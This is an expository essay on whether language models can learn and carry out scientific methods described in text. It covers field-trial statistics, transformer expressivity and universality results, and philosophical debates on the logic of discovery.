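# Can language models carry out scientific methods they know from text?

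## The claim and the premises it rests on

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue text it is given. Its training text includes scientific writing such as journal articles, textbooks, laboratory protocols, and manuals for instruments and software. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, some people have inferred that such a model could in principle do research itself, by carrying out the methods described in its training text and combining them to suit new problems. A method here is any procedure that researchers use, such as a controlled comparison, a statistical test or a laboratory protocol. Methodology means choosing, ordering and combining methods for a particular problem.

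### One small project and the texts behind it

Suppose a soybean grower wants to know whether nitrogen fertiliser raises yield. Neighbouring strips of a field always differ a little in yield, even when treated alike, so comparing one treated strip with the strip next to it can't answer the question. In *Running On-Farm Strip Trials*, Nafziger (2014) has the grower pick the most uniform part of the field, using an old yield map if there is one, and mark out twelve strips in six neighbouring pairs. The grower then randomly chooses one strip in each pair to receive nitrogen. Nafziger specifies how much to spread and between which growth stages, and adds that if the machine might damage the crop, the grower should also drive it down the untreated strips without spreading anything, so that any damage is the same in all twelve. At harvest, the grower cuts the same width from every strip, records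 the yields and averages them by treatment.

Could the difference between the two averages be luck? Nafziger leaves this to a statistical analysis or an adviser, so the grower has to look elsewhere for the procedure. Baldwin, in *Using the t Test to Compare Two Treatments*, supplies it in thirteen steps for anyone whose calculator has a square-root key. The grower subtracts one yield from the other in each pair, averages the six differences, and adds up the squared deviations of the differences from that average. With SS for this sum and n for the number of pairs, the steps amount to

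least significant difference = t × √(SS / (n(n − 1)))

where t comes from a printed table and depends on n and on how confident the grower wants to be. An average difference below this threshold is too small to support a conclusion. In Baldwin's invented example, about strawberries and a compost spray, SS is 850, n is 6 and t is 2.57 for 95 per cent confidence, which gives a threshold of 13.67. The average difference is 15, so the grower concludes that the spray raised the yield. Baldwin even reminds readers that taking 5 from −5 leaves −10.

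The reasons for laying out a trial in this way come from older, more theoretical writing. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, the statistician R. A. Fisher (1926) sought designs that would make a comparison more precise and also give a valid estimate of its error. Fisher thought experimenters had somewhat confused these two aims.

Even this small trial combines a controlled comparison, replication, random assignment, a routine for measuring yield and a significance test. Descriptions of these methods are spread across an advisory bulletin, a worked guide, a research article, textbooks and any manuals that come with the harvester and the spreadsheet.

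Someone also has to decide that these are the right methods. Oregon State University Extension gives the example of a farmer, Jane, who wants to test a product that the county's agricultural agent has never heard of. Jane had planned to treat half of the field, but the agent recommends three replicated strips, at a rate midway between the two figures on the bag. The bag gives a suggested dose but no trial design, so the agent is applying a general method to a product that is new to him.

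### How a language model holds and uses a method

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. The training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens xₜ of the training text. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

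A network that has to predict the last line of a worked t test will do better if it can calculate the number than if it has only learned that a number belongs there. Training on enough such pages may therefore favour the ability to calculate, even though the training objective doesn't refer to statistics. Much of the argument depends on how strong this effect is, which is an empirical question.

A network with only this training continues text and often fails to answer requests. Given a question about field trials, it might produce five more questions about field trials. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning, and often on human ratings of its answers as well. One group of scientists calls the output of a model without these steps "rather uninspiring" in *How should the advancement of large language models affect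 the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), a debate among four such groups in the journal PNAS.

A model can hold a method in its weights or in its context, the text it draws on as it writes. If the training text contains many pages on the t test, those pages affect the weights, and the model can explain or attempt the test without a description in the prompt. A user can also put a method in context by pasting it into the prompt, as with Baldwin's thirteen steps. A method supplied this way may not have appeared in the training text, but its length is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

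Two further devices help a model use what it knows. The first is chain of thought, intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. The network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't do a long calculation in a single step. If the model first writes out the six differences, then their average, then the squared deviations, it can use each result to work out the next. The second is a scaffold, software around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. A scaffold might run the model's code, add the result to the context and call the model again.

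The choice of scaffold can change a result a great deal. Software blogger Simon Willison compared two scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to find their way in unfamiliar environments. It scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own scaffold, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7 per cent with the default scaffold, which cost more to run. The weights were the same both times, so a claim about what "the model" can do is usually about the model and its scaffold together.

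GPT-4 and the models of late 2026 are both built on text prediction, but they differ in ways that matter for the claim. A GPT-4-style model is a large neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text and then tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits that model's abilities to reinforcement learning as well as training on text. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that scored well. GPT-6 Astra also operates ordinary software, keeps notes when its context window fills up, and can search earlier windows.

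On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work at a computer's command line, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the next version scored 9 points higher. That version also set a record on an index that tests how well models interpret biological data and run experiments on a simulated system to infer how it works.

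METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, relates a model's success on software and research tasks to the time those tasks take a human expert. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a fitted curve puts the model's chance of success at one half. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. By February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about fourteen and a half hours, and METR (2026) had already noted that its collection contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Because these newer models learned partly from scored attempts, their successes are not straightforward evidence about what a model can learn from text.

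### How the claim was put in 2023

Two months after the release of GPT-4, Roman Leventov's *An LLM-based "exemplary actor"* (2023) described a future system that would work directly from books to produce ethically and scientifically sound plans. The post appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems act as people intend, and the system was meant to serve that aim. Leventov assumed a model at the level of "GPT-5/6" that could process hundreds of thousands of tokens at once. The system would have approved textbooks on subjects such as epistemology, rationality, physics and ethics, as well as tools including specialised AI systems for scientific modelling, a calculation engine and a knowledge base.

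In this procedure, the model reads a description of a situation and drafts a plan, explaining why it is the best one. It then loads a textbook into its context and criticises the plan using the book's theory. A check filters out forced or trivial criticisms, and the model revises the plan using the rest. It repeats these steps with the next textbook, and goes through the whole set repeatedly until no book prompts a further revision.

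Leventov's system puts the methods in the model's context, where people can choose and inspect them, and uses tools for work that text does badly. The wider claim about research includes both ideas. But the system delivers plans and predictions, and Leventov openly assumes its ability to do science. This assumption, which Leventov calls "LLM optimism", is that some future model will be able to produce new theories and reach sound conclusions through self-criticism at least as well as the smartest humans.

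The textbooks are supposed to agree with one another, but Leventov concedes that in most fields the best current theories are either unsatisfactory or inconsistent with the rest. Scientists at the AI laboratories would have to fix this, and Leventov assumes that the system built around the model could do this theoretical work with little or no supervision.

Leventov calls another assumption non-trivial: that repeated criticism in words will produce a plan that really conforms to the textbook theory. Criticism in ordinary language may work for simple feedback on behaviour but be too imprecise for elaborate plans. The model's written explanation may also not reflect the process that produced the plan.

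Some of what Leventov had to imagine now exists. In OpenAI's tests of recall from long texts, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent at lengths of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent at up to a million. But a model that can find the right passage in a textbook may still fail to reason as the textbook requires, and recall scores do not test the assumption about criticism.

In *Towards Autonomous Hypothesis Verification via Language Models with Minimal Guidance*, Takagi, Yamauchi and Kumagai (2023) held that an AI that truly conducts research must independently generate hypotheses, design a plan to verify them and execute the plan. They prompted an existing model, GPT-4, to propose hypotheses about a toy problem in machine learning and to write the Python code to check them. This problem favours the model because, unlike a soybean trial, a machine learning experiment can consist entirely of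 code, so a model can in effect write the whole experiment.

*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a fictional debate, concisely states the idea behind such attempts. One character, Simplicia, argues that a model doing cognitive work generalises from patterns in its training data, and that these patterns are "the reasoning steps that a human would use to solve the problem". Simplicia points to SayCan, a system that turns a vague request about a spill into a list of subtasks for a robot, such as finding a sponge and picking it up. Another example is Voyager, which plays Minecraft by having GPT-4 write code and decide which function to write next. In both systems, the model plans the steps and something else carries them out.

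### The argument in five premises

Writers on the subject usually leave some of the steps unstated. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Research consists of applying and combining methods (P1).
2. Text describes those methods fully enough for a competent reader to carry them out (P2).
3. A language model can learn from text to carry out methods that text describes in this way (P3).
4. The model can choose and combine methods for a problem that is new to it (P4).
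5. Tools can supply whatever in the methods is not text, such as spreading fertiliser or weighing a crop (P5).
6. Therefore a language model with tools could in principle do research.

The phrase "in principle" can refer to several kinds of possibility. *Automating Science with AI*, for instance, asks whether AI could automate science given the intrinsic logic of AI and of science. That is a separate question from whether any existing system does so.

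Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "described" means. Utah State University Extension's *On-Farm Research Guide* presents the scientific method as six steps: make observations, ask a question, form a hypothesis, develop and conduct an experiment, draw conclusions, and report the results. These steps accurately describe how a field trial goes, but a grower who had only them would not know how many strips to mark out, how to assign the treatments, or what to do with the yields. Nafziger and Baldwin describe the trial in the stronger sense that a grower could carry it out from their pages.

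N(m) means "some text outlines method m", F(m) means "text describes m fully enough to follow", and E(m) means "the model, with its tools, can carry out m". P3 and P5 together let us infer E(m) from F(m), but not from N(m), so P2 has to assert F(m) for every method that the research needs. N(m) is true of almost any published method, and it is easy to accept P2 because N(m) is true and then use P2 as if F(m) had been shown, which makes the argument invalid.

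"Fully enough" also depends on the reader. Baldwin assumes someone who can use a calculator and read a table, and Nafziger assumes someone who can recognise when a soybean plant is in full flower. A single text doesn't have to be complete, since another can supply what it leaves out, as Baldwin's guide does for Nafziger's bulletin. P2 can therefore be true of scientific writing as a whole even if it is false of most single documents, but finding and combining the right documents is then part of what the model must do under P4. The serious threat to P2 is tacit knowledge, which people use in skilled work but have not stated or cannot state. If a method depends on such knowledge, reading more texts will not supply it.

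The argument does not depend on the model being conscious or wanting to know whether nitrogen works. If a system lays out a sound trial, gets the yields and calculates the threshold correctly, it has carried out those methods, whatever else is or is not going on inside it. The argument also does not depend on all sciences sharing one method. Under P1, geologists, chemists and agronomists may use quite different methods, provided that what they do consists of methods and combinations of them.

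That proviso is the part of P1 most open to challenge. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that correct findings are not very hard to produce, for example by joining several known facts in a simple logical chain. The hard part is finding a new result that is interesting and important, which researchers judge partly by taste and fashion. If this judgement is part of research but is not itself a method, a system could satisfy P2 to P5 and still produce results that are correct but trivial.

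### Describing, learning and carrying out

Discussions of the claim often conflate three assertions about a method: that text describes it, that a model can learn it, and that a model can carry it out reliably. Long multiplication shows the difference. Schoolbooks describe it completely, and a GPT-4-style model can recite the rule. Yet Binz and colleagues report that the most capable models of the time repeatedly failed to multiply two four-digit numbers when asked directly for the answer. The models did not show the same weakness when writing code for the calculation. This matters for the grower with a t test to do, because a model that knows Baldwin's thirteen steps might still get the squares wrong when it calculates them without running code. A scaffold with a code interpreter would remove most of that risk.

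Competence in one research task is also poor evidence of competence in another. Lehr (2024) tested two GPT models in several research roles. They were flawed but rapidly improving as librarians and decent as research ethicists, and they could generate data in simple domains with known characteristics. Neither model succeeded at predicting new results that were absent from its training data.

A model's horizon depends on the success rate one requires. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of fourteen and a half hours at a success rate of 50 per cent, but only about one hour at 80 per cent. How much this weakens the argument depends on whether failed attempts can be identified and discarded. A model can fail often and still be useful where there is a verifier, meaning a procedure that checks a result without trusting whoever produced it. Mathematical proofs and software may come with such a check,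 but the soybean grower has only one harvest a year and so cannot make many attempts.

### Who accepts the conclusion

The four groups in the PNAS debate discussed how language models should affect scientific practice, so none of them addresses the five premises directly, but their positions show where the disagreements lie. Eric Schulz and colleagues come closest to accepting the conclusion. They regard working with a model as not fundamentally different from working with a research assistant or a doctoral student, and GPT-4 wrote the first draft of their contribution from their meeting notes. They insist that researchers check a model's output, as they would check anyone's. But they see no reason to exclude a model from choosing research topics if it has proved good at this and stays within ethical and legal rules.

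Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West reject the conclusion on two grounds. First, they argue that a language model represents the distribution of word forms in text and not the information a reader gets from the text, which in effect denies P3. This objection can be tested, because a model that works out the right threshold from yields it has never seen has followed the method, whether or not we say it understands the text. Second, they expected language models to be less effective than specialised tools for most scientific tasks. That forecast now looks doubtful for mathematics, where the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The result is clearer evidence against the forecast than for P3, because reinforcement learning contributed to the model.

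Bender, Bergstrom and West also object that science is a social process, a conversation among scientists, and that papers are only the messages they send one another. This objection targets P1, and no test score can answer it. A defender of the argument can reply that reviewing, criticising and replying also have methods. Bender, Bergstrom and West would say that this reply leaves out accountability, since tools, unlike people, cannot take responsibility for their mistakes.

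Marco Marelli and colleagues welcome the use of language models but deny that the models are collaborators. They observe that nobody can tell in advance when a model will err, especially at the edges of knowledge, where there is probably less training text. If they are right, this weakens P4 more than P3, because a new problem is almost by definition at the edge of knowledge.

Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman accept that AI may eventually do some scientific work better than people, including generating hypotheses, but they oppose fully replacing human scientists even if no technical barrier remained. They think people should still decide which problems matter and understand the answers, because the purpose of basic science is human understanding. Their position is compatible with the conclusion that a model could do research.

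Outside the debate, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted in 2023, in a passage that Binz and colleagues quote, that the AI of 2026 would be a trustworthy co-author when combined with proof checkers, internet search and symbolic mathematics software. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) are more reserved about science as a whole. In *AI in Science*, they treat AI as a tool for augmenting research, not fully automating it. They divide knowledge production into stages and model AI as a better way to search possible combinations, which is close to the picture of research in P1. They also find its value uneven. It helps strongly with design, as in the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and more subtly with generating questions.

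## What "in principle" means for a language model

People who conclude that a language model could in principle do research may mean any of three things. They may mean that research is expressible by the network, meaning that at least one setting of its weights would make it do research. They may mean that research is learnable, meaning that training on existing text would arrive at such a setting. Or they may mean that research is affordable, meaning that some existing system can already do it at a cost someone would bear.

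The argument from scientific writing depends on research being learnable, not just expressible. Weights that can do research either exist or don't, whatever scientists have written down, so the training text doesn't affect whether research is expressible. An affordable system that does research would not settle whether research can be learned from text, since its abilities might come from reinforcement learning, as GPT-6 Astra's partly do. Yet *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes that much of the theory concerns what transformers, the networks behind most language models, can express, not what they can learn.

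### Ammann's case for automated science

Nora Ammann's *Automating Science with AI* considers only full automation, in which AI systems need no human scientist after training. It begins with a sceptic's argument against this possibility. Scientists need abstractions, such as energy and mass, that hold in situations nobody has examined, and they need to reason deductively with them, for instance to work out what a hypothesis predicts. But a machine learning system fits a function to its training data, and the fit may fail when the data change. Such systems were also bad at exact tasks, such as arithmetic, that a few lines of ordinary code handle reliably. The sceptic concludes that nobody could trust the theories these systems produced.

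The complaint about deduction is less convincing now. Ammann's most recent sources date from 2023, and a general-purpose model has since helped to prove a new bound on the gaps between primes. The worry about unfamiliar situations, which Marelli and colleagues share, is harder to dismiss.

One of Ammann's two replies is that neural networks are universal function approximators. Whenever a model's error is too large, a more accurate model exists, so with enough computing power some network must come close enough to "the science-making function". This might take a lot of computing power, but Ammann doubts that science needs great accuracy, since engineers still rely on classical physics even though relativity has shown it to be only approximately true.

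The other reply is that human scientists have similar limits. Several leading theories describe the brain, too, as a large inference machine built from continuous processes, yet people can reason deductively. Scientists also choose bad abstractions, such as phlogiston and the ether, and favour evidence for what they already believe. Science advances anyway, perhaps because scientific communities filter out their members' errors, and a group of flawed AI systems might do the same.

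The comparison with people defeats the sceptic's inference because it shows that fallible, continuous machinery can do science. It is weaker evidence about learning from text, since human scientists also learn by handling things and seeing what happens. Ammann concludes that the case against automated science fails, and that the replies give some support to the idea that it is plausible in practice. The approximation theorem may not be enough to support the second conclusion.

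### What the approximation theorem guarantees

One of the versions that Ammann cites comes from Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. Their simplest networks have a single hidden layer of q units and compute

f(x) = β₁Ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + β_qΨ(w_q·x + b_q)

Here x is a list of r numbers, the w, b and β are weights, and Ψ is a "squashing function", which never decreases and runs from 0 to 1. For any continuous function g, any closed and bounded set K of inputs, and any error ε above zero, some number of units and choice of weights make |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

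The guarantee is weaker for functions that are not continuous, because it depends on a probability distribution over the inputs. It covers virtually every function that arises in applications. For any distribution and any ε > 0, some network is wrong by more than ε with probability less than ε.

The theorem requires a fixed number of inputs, which come from a bounded set or a known distribution, a target with one definite output for each input, and as many hidden units as the approximation needs. Hornik and colleagues do not work out how many units that is. They note that a network may still fail in practice because it has too few units, has learned inadequately, or has a target with no deterministic relationship to the input.

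"The science-making function" meets the condition on inputs, because a context window holds a limited number of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so a fixed list of bounded numbers can encode it. The condition of a single definite output is harder to meet, because two competent agronomists may look at the same yields and propose different experiments. We could let g give a probability for each possible next step, or copy the choices of one good scientist. But then someone has to specify which choices count as good science, and philosophers have long disputed whether any rule leads from evidence to good new hypotheses. Ammann's reply assumes that there is a function to approximate.

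Even if there is one, the theorem guarantees very little, as another result in the same paper shows. A network with n hidden units can reproduce any outputs for any n distinct inputs. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a network with 81 million hidden units could give the exact product of every pair, in effect as a multiplication table with one unit per entry. Although such weights exist, models of GPT-4's time kept getting these products wrong when asked directly for the answer. A table of this kind is not feasible for text, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token texts has about 4,700 digits. A far smaller network might work, but the theorem does not guarantee that one exists.

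The version with probabilities also doesn't answer Ammann's sceptic. It allows errors of any size on a small share of the inputs. If the distribution comes from past scientific problems, the network may make those errors on the truly new ones.

### What a transformer can compute

The 1989 theorem concerns much simpler networks than those in language models. A transformer passes a text's tokens through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from the positions before it. A layer can process all positions at the same time, so the number of sequential steps in one pass through the network equals the number of layers, however long the text is.

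Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe the consequences using complexity classes, which group problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with input length. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These problems can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of stages, each made of many components that work in parallel, some of which take majority votes.

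Suppose a technician swaps five tubes in a rack, two at a time, following a long list. Someone reading the list in order can easily track the tubes. But if TC⁰ is as limited as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer can give the final arrangement in a single pass for lists of every length.

Chain of thought removes this limit because each token the model writes gives it another pass through the network. The gain depends on the number of tokens it writes.

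| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Only problems in L, which need working memory that grows no faster than log n |
| In proportion to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can settle in one reading (the regular languages), but nothing that needs memory growing faster than n |
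| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly the class P: yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |

The gains follow from a proof that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. The proof assumes an idealised network. Its internal numbers become more precise as the text grows, it divides its attention equally among only the best-matching positions, and one of its standard operations is slightly more general than usual. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably intractable in practice.

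These results remove one objection to P3, that a transformer has too few layers for a long derivation. The objection holds only if the model answers without writing out its working.

### A model as the controller of a written procedure

The results are stronger when there is no limit on the number of steps. A Turing machine has a table of rules and a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol. At each step it reads the symbol in the current cell and looks up the rule for that symbol and its current state. The rule gives the symbol to write, which way to move by one cell, and the next state. According to the Church–Turing thesis, for every purely mechanical procedure there is a Turing machine that can carry it out. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it.

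In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Schuurmans used the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights, as the controller of a universal machine with fifteen states and two symbols, 0 and 1. Simple software stored the tape, the current position and a prompt for each state. In every cycle, the software inserted the symbol from the current cell into the prompt for the current state and sent the result to the model. The prompt contained worked examples of "if … then" statements, followed by the statement for that state. The model replied with the symbol to write, the move and the next state, and the software stored all three.

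Suppose the tape reads 1, 0, 0, 0 and the machine starts in state A at the first cell. Its first four steps are:

| Step | State | Cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | right | A |
| 2 | A | 2 | 0 | 0 | right | B |
| 3 | B | 3 | 0 | 1 | right | C |
| 4 | C | 4 | 0 | 0 | left | G |

The tape now reads 1, 0, 1, 0. At each step, the model only had to check one condition and copy the right line, regardless of what the whole computation was for.

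Schuurmans set the model to give the same reply whenever it received the same prompt, so testing each possible prompt once was enough to check the whole machine. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but the symbol makes no difference in state F, which leaves 29 cases. The model got all of them right. A run of any length will therefore be correct, provided the memory never fills up.

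There is no such list for a soybean trial, because each new field and season can produce a prompt that nobody has tested. Long procedures become fragile when steps can fail. If each step independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of error, only about 37 per cent of runs get through a thousand steps without one. How often real models fail over many steps has to be measured.

Schuurmans found the model's behaviour brittle even on this small task. Some other models failed. This one had 540 billion parameters and was a universal computer, but it could not reliably handle "if … then … else", which programming students learn early. Schuurmans therefore rewrote the rules without the "else".

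Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved a related result about prompts in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They designed a single transformer by hand and showed that, for every computable function φ, some prompt makes this transformer compute φ(x) for every input x. The prompt lists elementary instructions: move along one of two tapes, write 0 or 1, jump to another instruction if the cell holds a certain symbol, or halt. The transformer's chain of thought records the execution. A computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine needs at most on the order of t log t chain-of-thought steps. Qiu and colleagues assume exact arithmetic and attention that goes entirely to the best match.

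The prompt in the proof is a complete program in a sort of machine code, not ordinary English like Baldwin's guide to the t test, so the theorem doesn't show that a model can carry out any method someone puts in its context. It also doesn't help anyone find the right prompt. If a computable procedure could discover what limits soybean yields, a prompt for it exists, but whoever wrote that prompt would already have written a program that does the research.

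### Universal computers that are not scientists

Schuurmans's machine needed software outside the model to hold the tape. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used the model's own text as the memory instead. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read two symbols at a time, starting from the front of the text, and added its output to the end. With one carefully designed prompt, it correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system.

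This way of computing is very slow. By their formula, moving one cell to the right on a tape of 100 symbols, including the end marker, generally takes 980,400 calls to the model. The proof also needs text that can grow without limit and a way of reading it that ordinary chatbots don't use.

A corollary in the same paper gives a stronger reason not to infer research ability from universality. The construction also works for a 4-gram model, a table that chooses the next symbol based on the previous three. If universality in this sense were enough to do science in principle, this table could do so too.

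Training is also unnecessary. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, got Llama 4, a model from Meta, to execute a smaller universal system of 1,857 rules. They then did the same with untrained networks, whose weights stayed random. They trained a separate codebook to translate the system's symbols into inputs to which the random network happened to respond correctly. They conclude that training makes a model more "programmable", meaning that people can more easily find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want, but does not make it more expressive.

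Lewandowski and colleagues infer that models fail at planning or logic because the right prompt hasn't been found, not because of an inherent limit on what they can compute. They may be right, but then universality can't help predict which research tasks a model can do, because any failure is compatible with it. The argument depends on whether an ordinary description of a method, or of a problem, is enough to get a model to carry out the method, and the proof of universality doesn't settle that.

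### Which procedures training finds

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, calls universality "a possibility result, not a training guarantee". Theorists have begun to study what training does guarantee, mostly using small networks and simple problems.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected by a chain of links. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve it exactly if no two connected points are more than 3ᴸ links apart (nine links for two layers). The model learns an exact algorithm if most training networks are within this limit, but networks beyond it push the model towards a crude rule based on how many links each point has. When Ye and colleagues removed the networks beyond the limit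 from the training data, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm.

The right weights existed for the simplified transformer, but whether training reached them depended on the data. Scientists don't write papers to suit a network's capacity, so a model trained on their work could similarly learn a rule of thumb instead of the method a paper uses. Chain of thought may reduce this risk by breaking a long problem into steps that are each within the model's capacity, provided the training text shows those steps.

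Other work tries to predict which procedures are easy to learn. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* describes a 2024 conjecture that transformers can begin to learn a function only if, roughly speaking, its answer depends on a small, fixed number of the input tokens. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) starts from C-RASP, a programming language whose programs can run as transformers, and estimates how many training examples a transformer needs. These estimates help explain why transformers easily learn to check that brackets balance. The order of training can also matter. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026), a network provably learns one toy task when its output layer is trained in two phases, with a single step of attention training between them. The paper presents itself as only a first step towards a theory of what transformers can learn.

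Some results are encouraging for P3. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) concerns a standard routine for analysing matrices. It also cites a 2025 proof that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths through trees by writing out the steps. Training may also take a model beyond the method in its examples. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) examines transformers that learn from the written steps of a teacher algorithm and, as its title indicates, arrive at a faster algorithm, which carries over part of each step into the next. So a model that learns from descriptions of methods may not be limited to those methods. But in these studies the researchers chose the task and supplied examples made for it, whereas a GPT-4-style model has to extract its methods from papers that people wrote for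 one another.

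## Scientific method as something that can be written down

Even a model that extracted every method from the scientific literature could do research only if research consists of methods (P1). Philosophers have argued for four centuries about a related question, whether anyone could write down a procedure that leads from observations to new knowledge.

### The hope for a recipe

Many founders of modern science thought that scientific method could be written down. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discovery, logic of* (1998) lists Bacon, Descartes and Newton among those who claimed to have step-by-step procedures for generating new truths. Bacon published his in *Novum Organum* (1620). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Bacon's investigator arranges observations in tables of presences and absences, evaluates the tables, and refines the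 first results with further trials.

John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843) offered five methods for identifying causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method*, a researcher using them looks for circumstances that all cases of a phenomenon share, that are missing when it is missing, or that vary with it. The soybean trial applies the same idea, since the two strips in a pair should differ in nitrogen and as little else as possible.

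Ignaz Semmelweis's work on childbed fever, which the philosopher Carl Hempel recounts in *Scientific Inquiry*, shows how far such methods can take an investigator. Semmelweis was a physician at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. In the hospital's First Maternity Division, the fever killed 8.2 per cent of mothers in 1844, 6.8 per cent in 1845 and 11.4 per cent in 1846. In the Second Division, next door, it killed 2.3, 2.0 and 2.7 per cent. Following Mill's methods, Semmelweis would look for whatever else differed between the two divisions.

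Crowding could not be the cause, because the Second Division was more crowded. A priest on his way to the dying walked through the First Division's wards behind an attendant with a bell, and some people thought the fright weakened the patients. Semmelweis persuaded the priest to take another route in silence, but the death rate did not fall. It also did not fall when women in the First Division gave birth on their sides, as women in the Second did.

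In 1847, a student's scalpel punctured the finger of one of Semmelweis's colleagues during an autopsy, and the colleague died with the symptoms of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying "cadaveric matter" on their hands from the autopsy room to the wards. He ordered the students to wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and in 1848 the First Division's death rate was 1.27 per cent, slightly below the Second's.

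Mill's methods describe quite well how Semmelweis tested each suspected cause, but they don't explain how to find causes to test. The two divisions differed in many ways, and it took an accident to draw his attention to the one that mattered.

### Finding a hypothesis and testing it

Hempel argues against what he calls the narrow inductivist conception of science, in which researchers record all the facts without guessing which are important, then classify them, and only then generalise. The first stage would never end, because "all the facts" include the shape of every grain of sand. Researchers need a hypothesis, or at least a problem, before they can tell which facts are relevant.

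Hempel also held that no mechanical rule leads from data to a theory containing new terms. A rule applied to the hospital's records can recombine items in them, such as wards, dates, birth positions and deaths, but it will not produce the concept of cadaveric matter, which the records do not mention. In 1985 Hempel applied this argument to computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a computer could use only the concepts in the language people had given it.

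Other philosophers distinguished finding a hypothesis from justifying it. William Whewell wrote in 1840 that every discovery begins with a "happy thought" that no method can teach, though there are methods for developing and checking it. Hans Reichenbach's work in the 1930s made the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" standard. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper argued that how ideas arise is a question for psychology and that logic applies only to testing them.

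The logic of those tests is simple to write down. If hypothesis H implies observation I and I is false, then H is false, but H may still be false if I is true. The first version of Semmelweis's hypothesis passed its test but wrongly identified corpses as the only source of infection. He and his associates later examined a woman with a festering cancer and then, after only routine washing, twelve other women, eleven of whom died of the fever.

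Popper's position threatens the argument about language models less than it may seem to. If the origin of a hypothesis has no bearing on its merit, a model's guess deserves the same consideration as a physician's, and the testing that follows is method. But Popper gives no reason to expect a particular guesser to find a good hypothesis in a reasonable number of attempts. Semmelweis could not have tested ideas at random, because women kept dying during each test.

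### Discovery as search

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, thought that good guessing had a structure. His 1973 paper, *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?*, begins by noting that Karl Popper denied, early in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that such a logic exists.

Simon treated discovery as a kind of problem solving, and problem solving as search. A problem has a starting state, a goal state, and operators that turn one state into another. In chess, the states are arrangements of the pieces and the operators are moves. There are usually too many sequences of moves to try them all, so the solver relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising moves without guaranteeing success. For Simon, a logic of discovery is a set of heuristics that does better than blind trial and error. Since some heuristics work better than others, people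 can compare and improve them.

Simon and several colleagues built programs to test this idea. The best known, BACON, looks for numerical laws. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give three rules that it applies to columns of numbers X and Y:

- If X and Y rise together, calculate X/Y.
- If X rises as Y falls, calculate XY.
- If X is nearly constant, propose as a law that it always has this value.

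The program treats each new column exactly like the original ones, so it can form ratios of products, products of ratios and so on.

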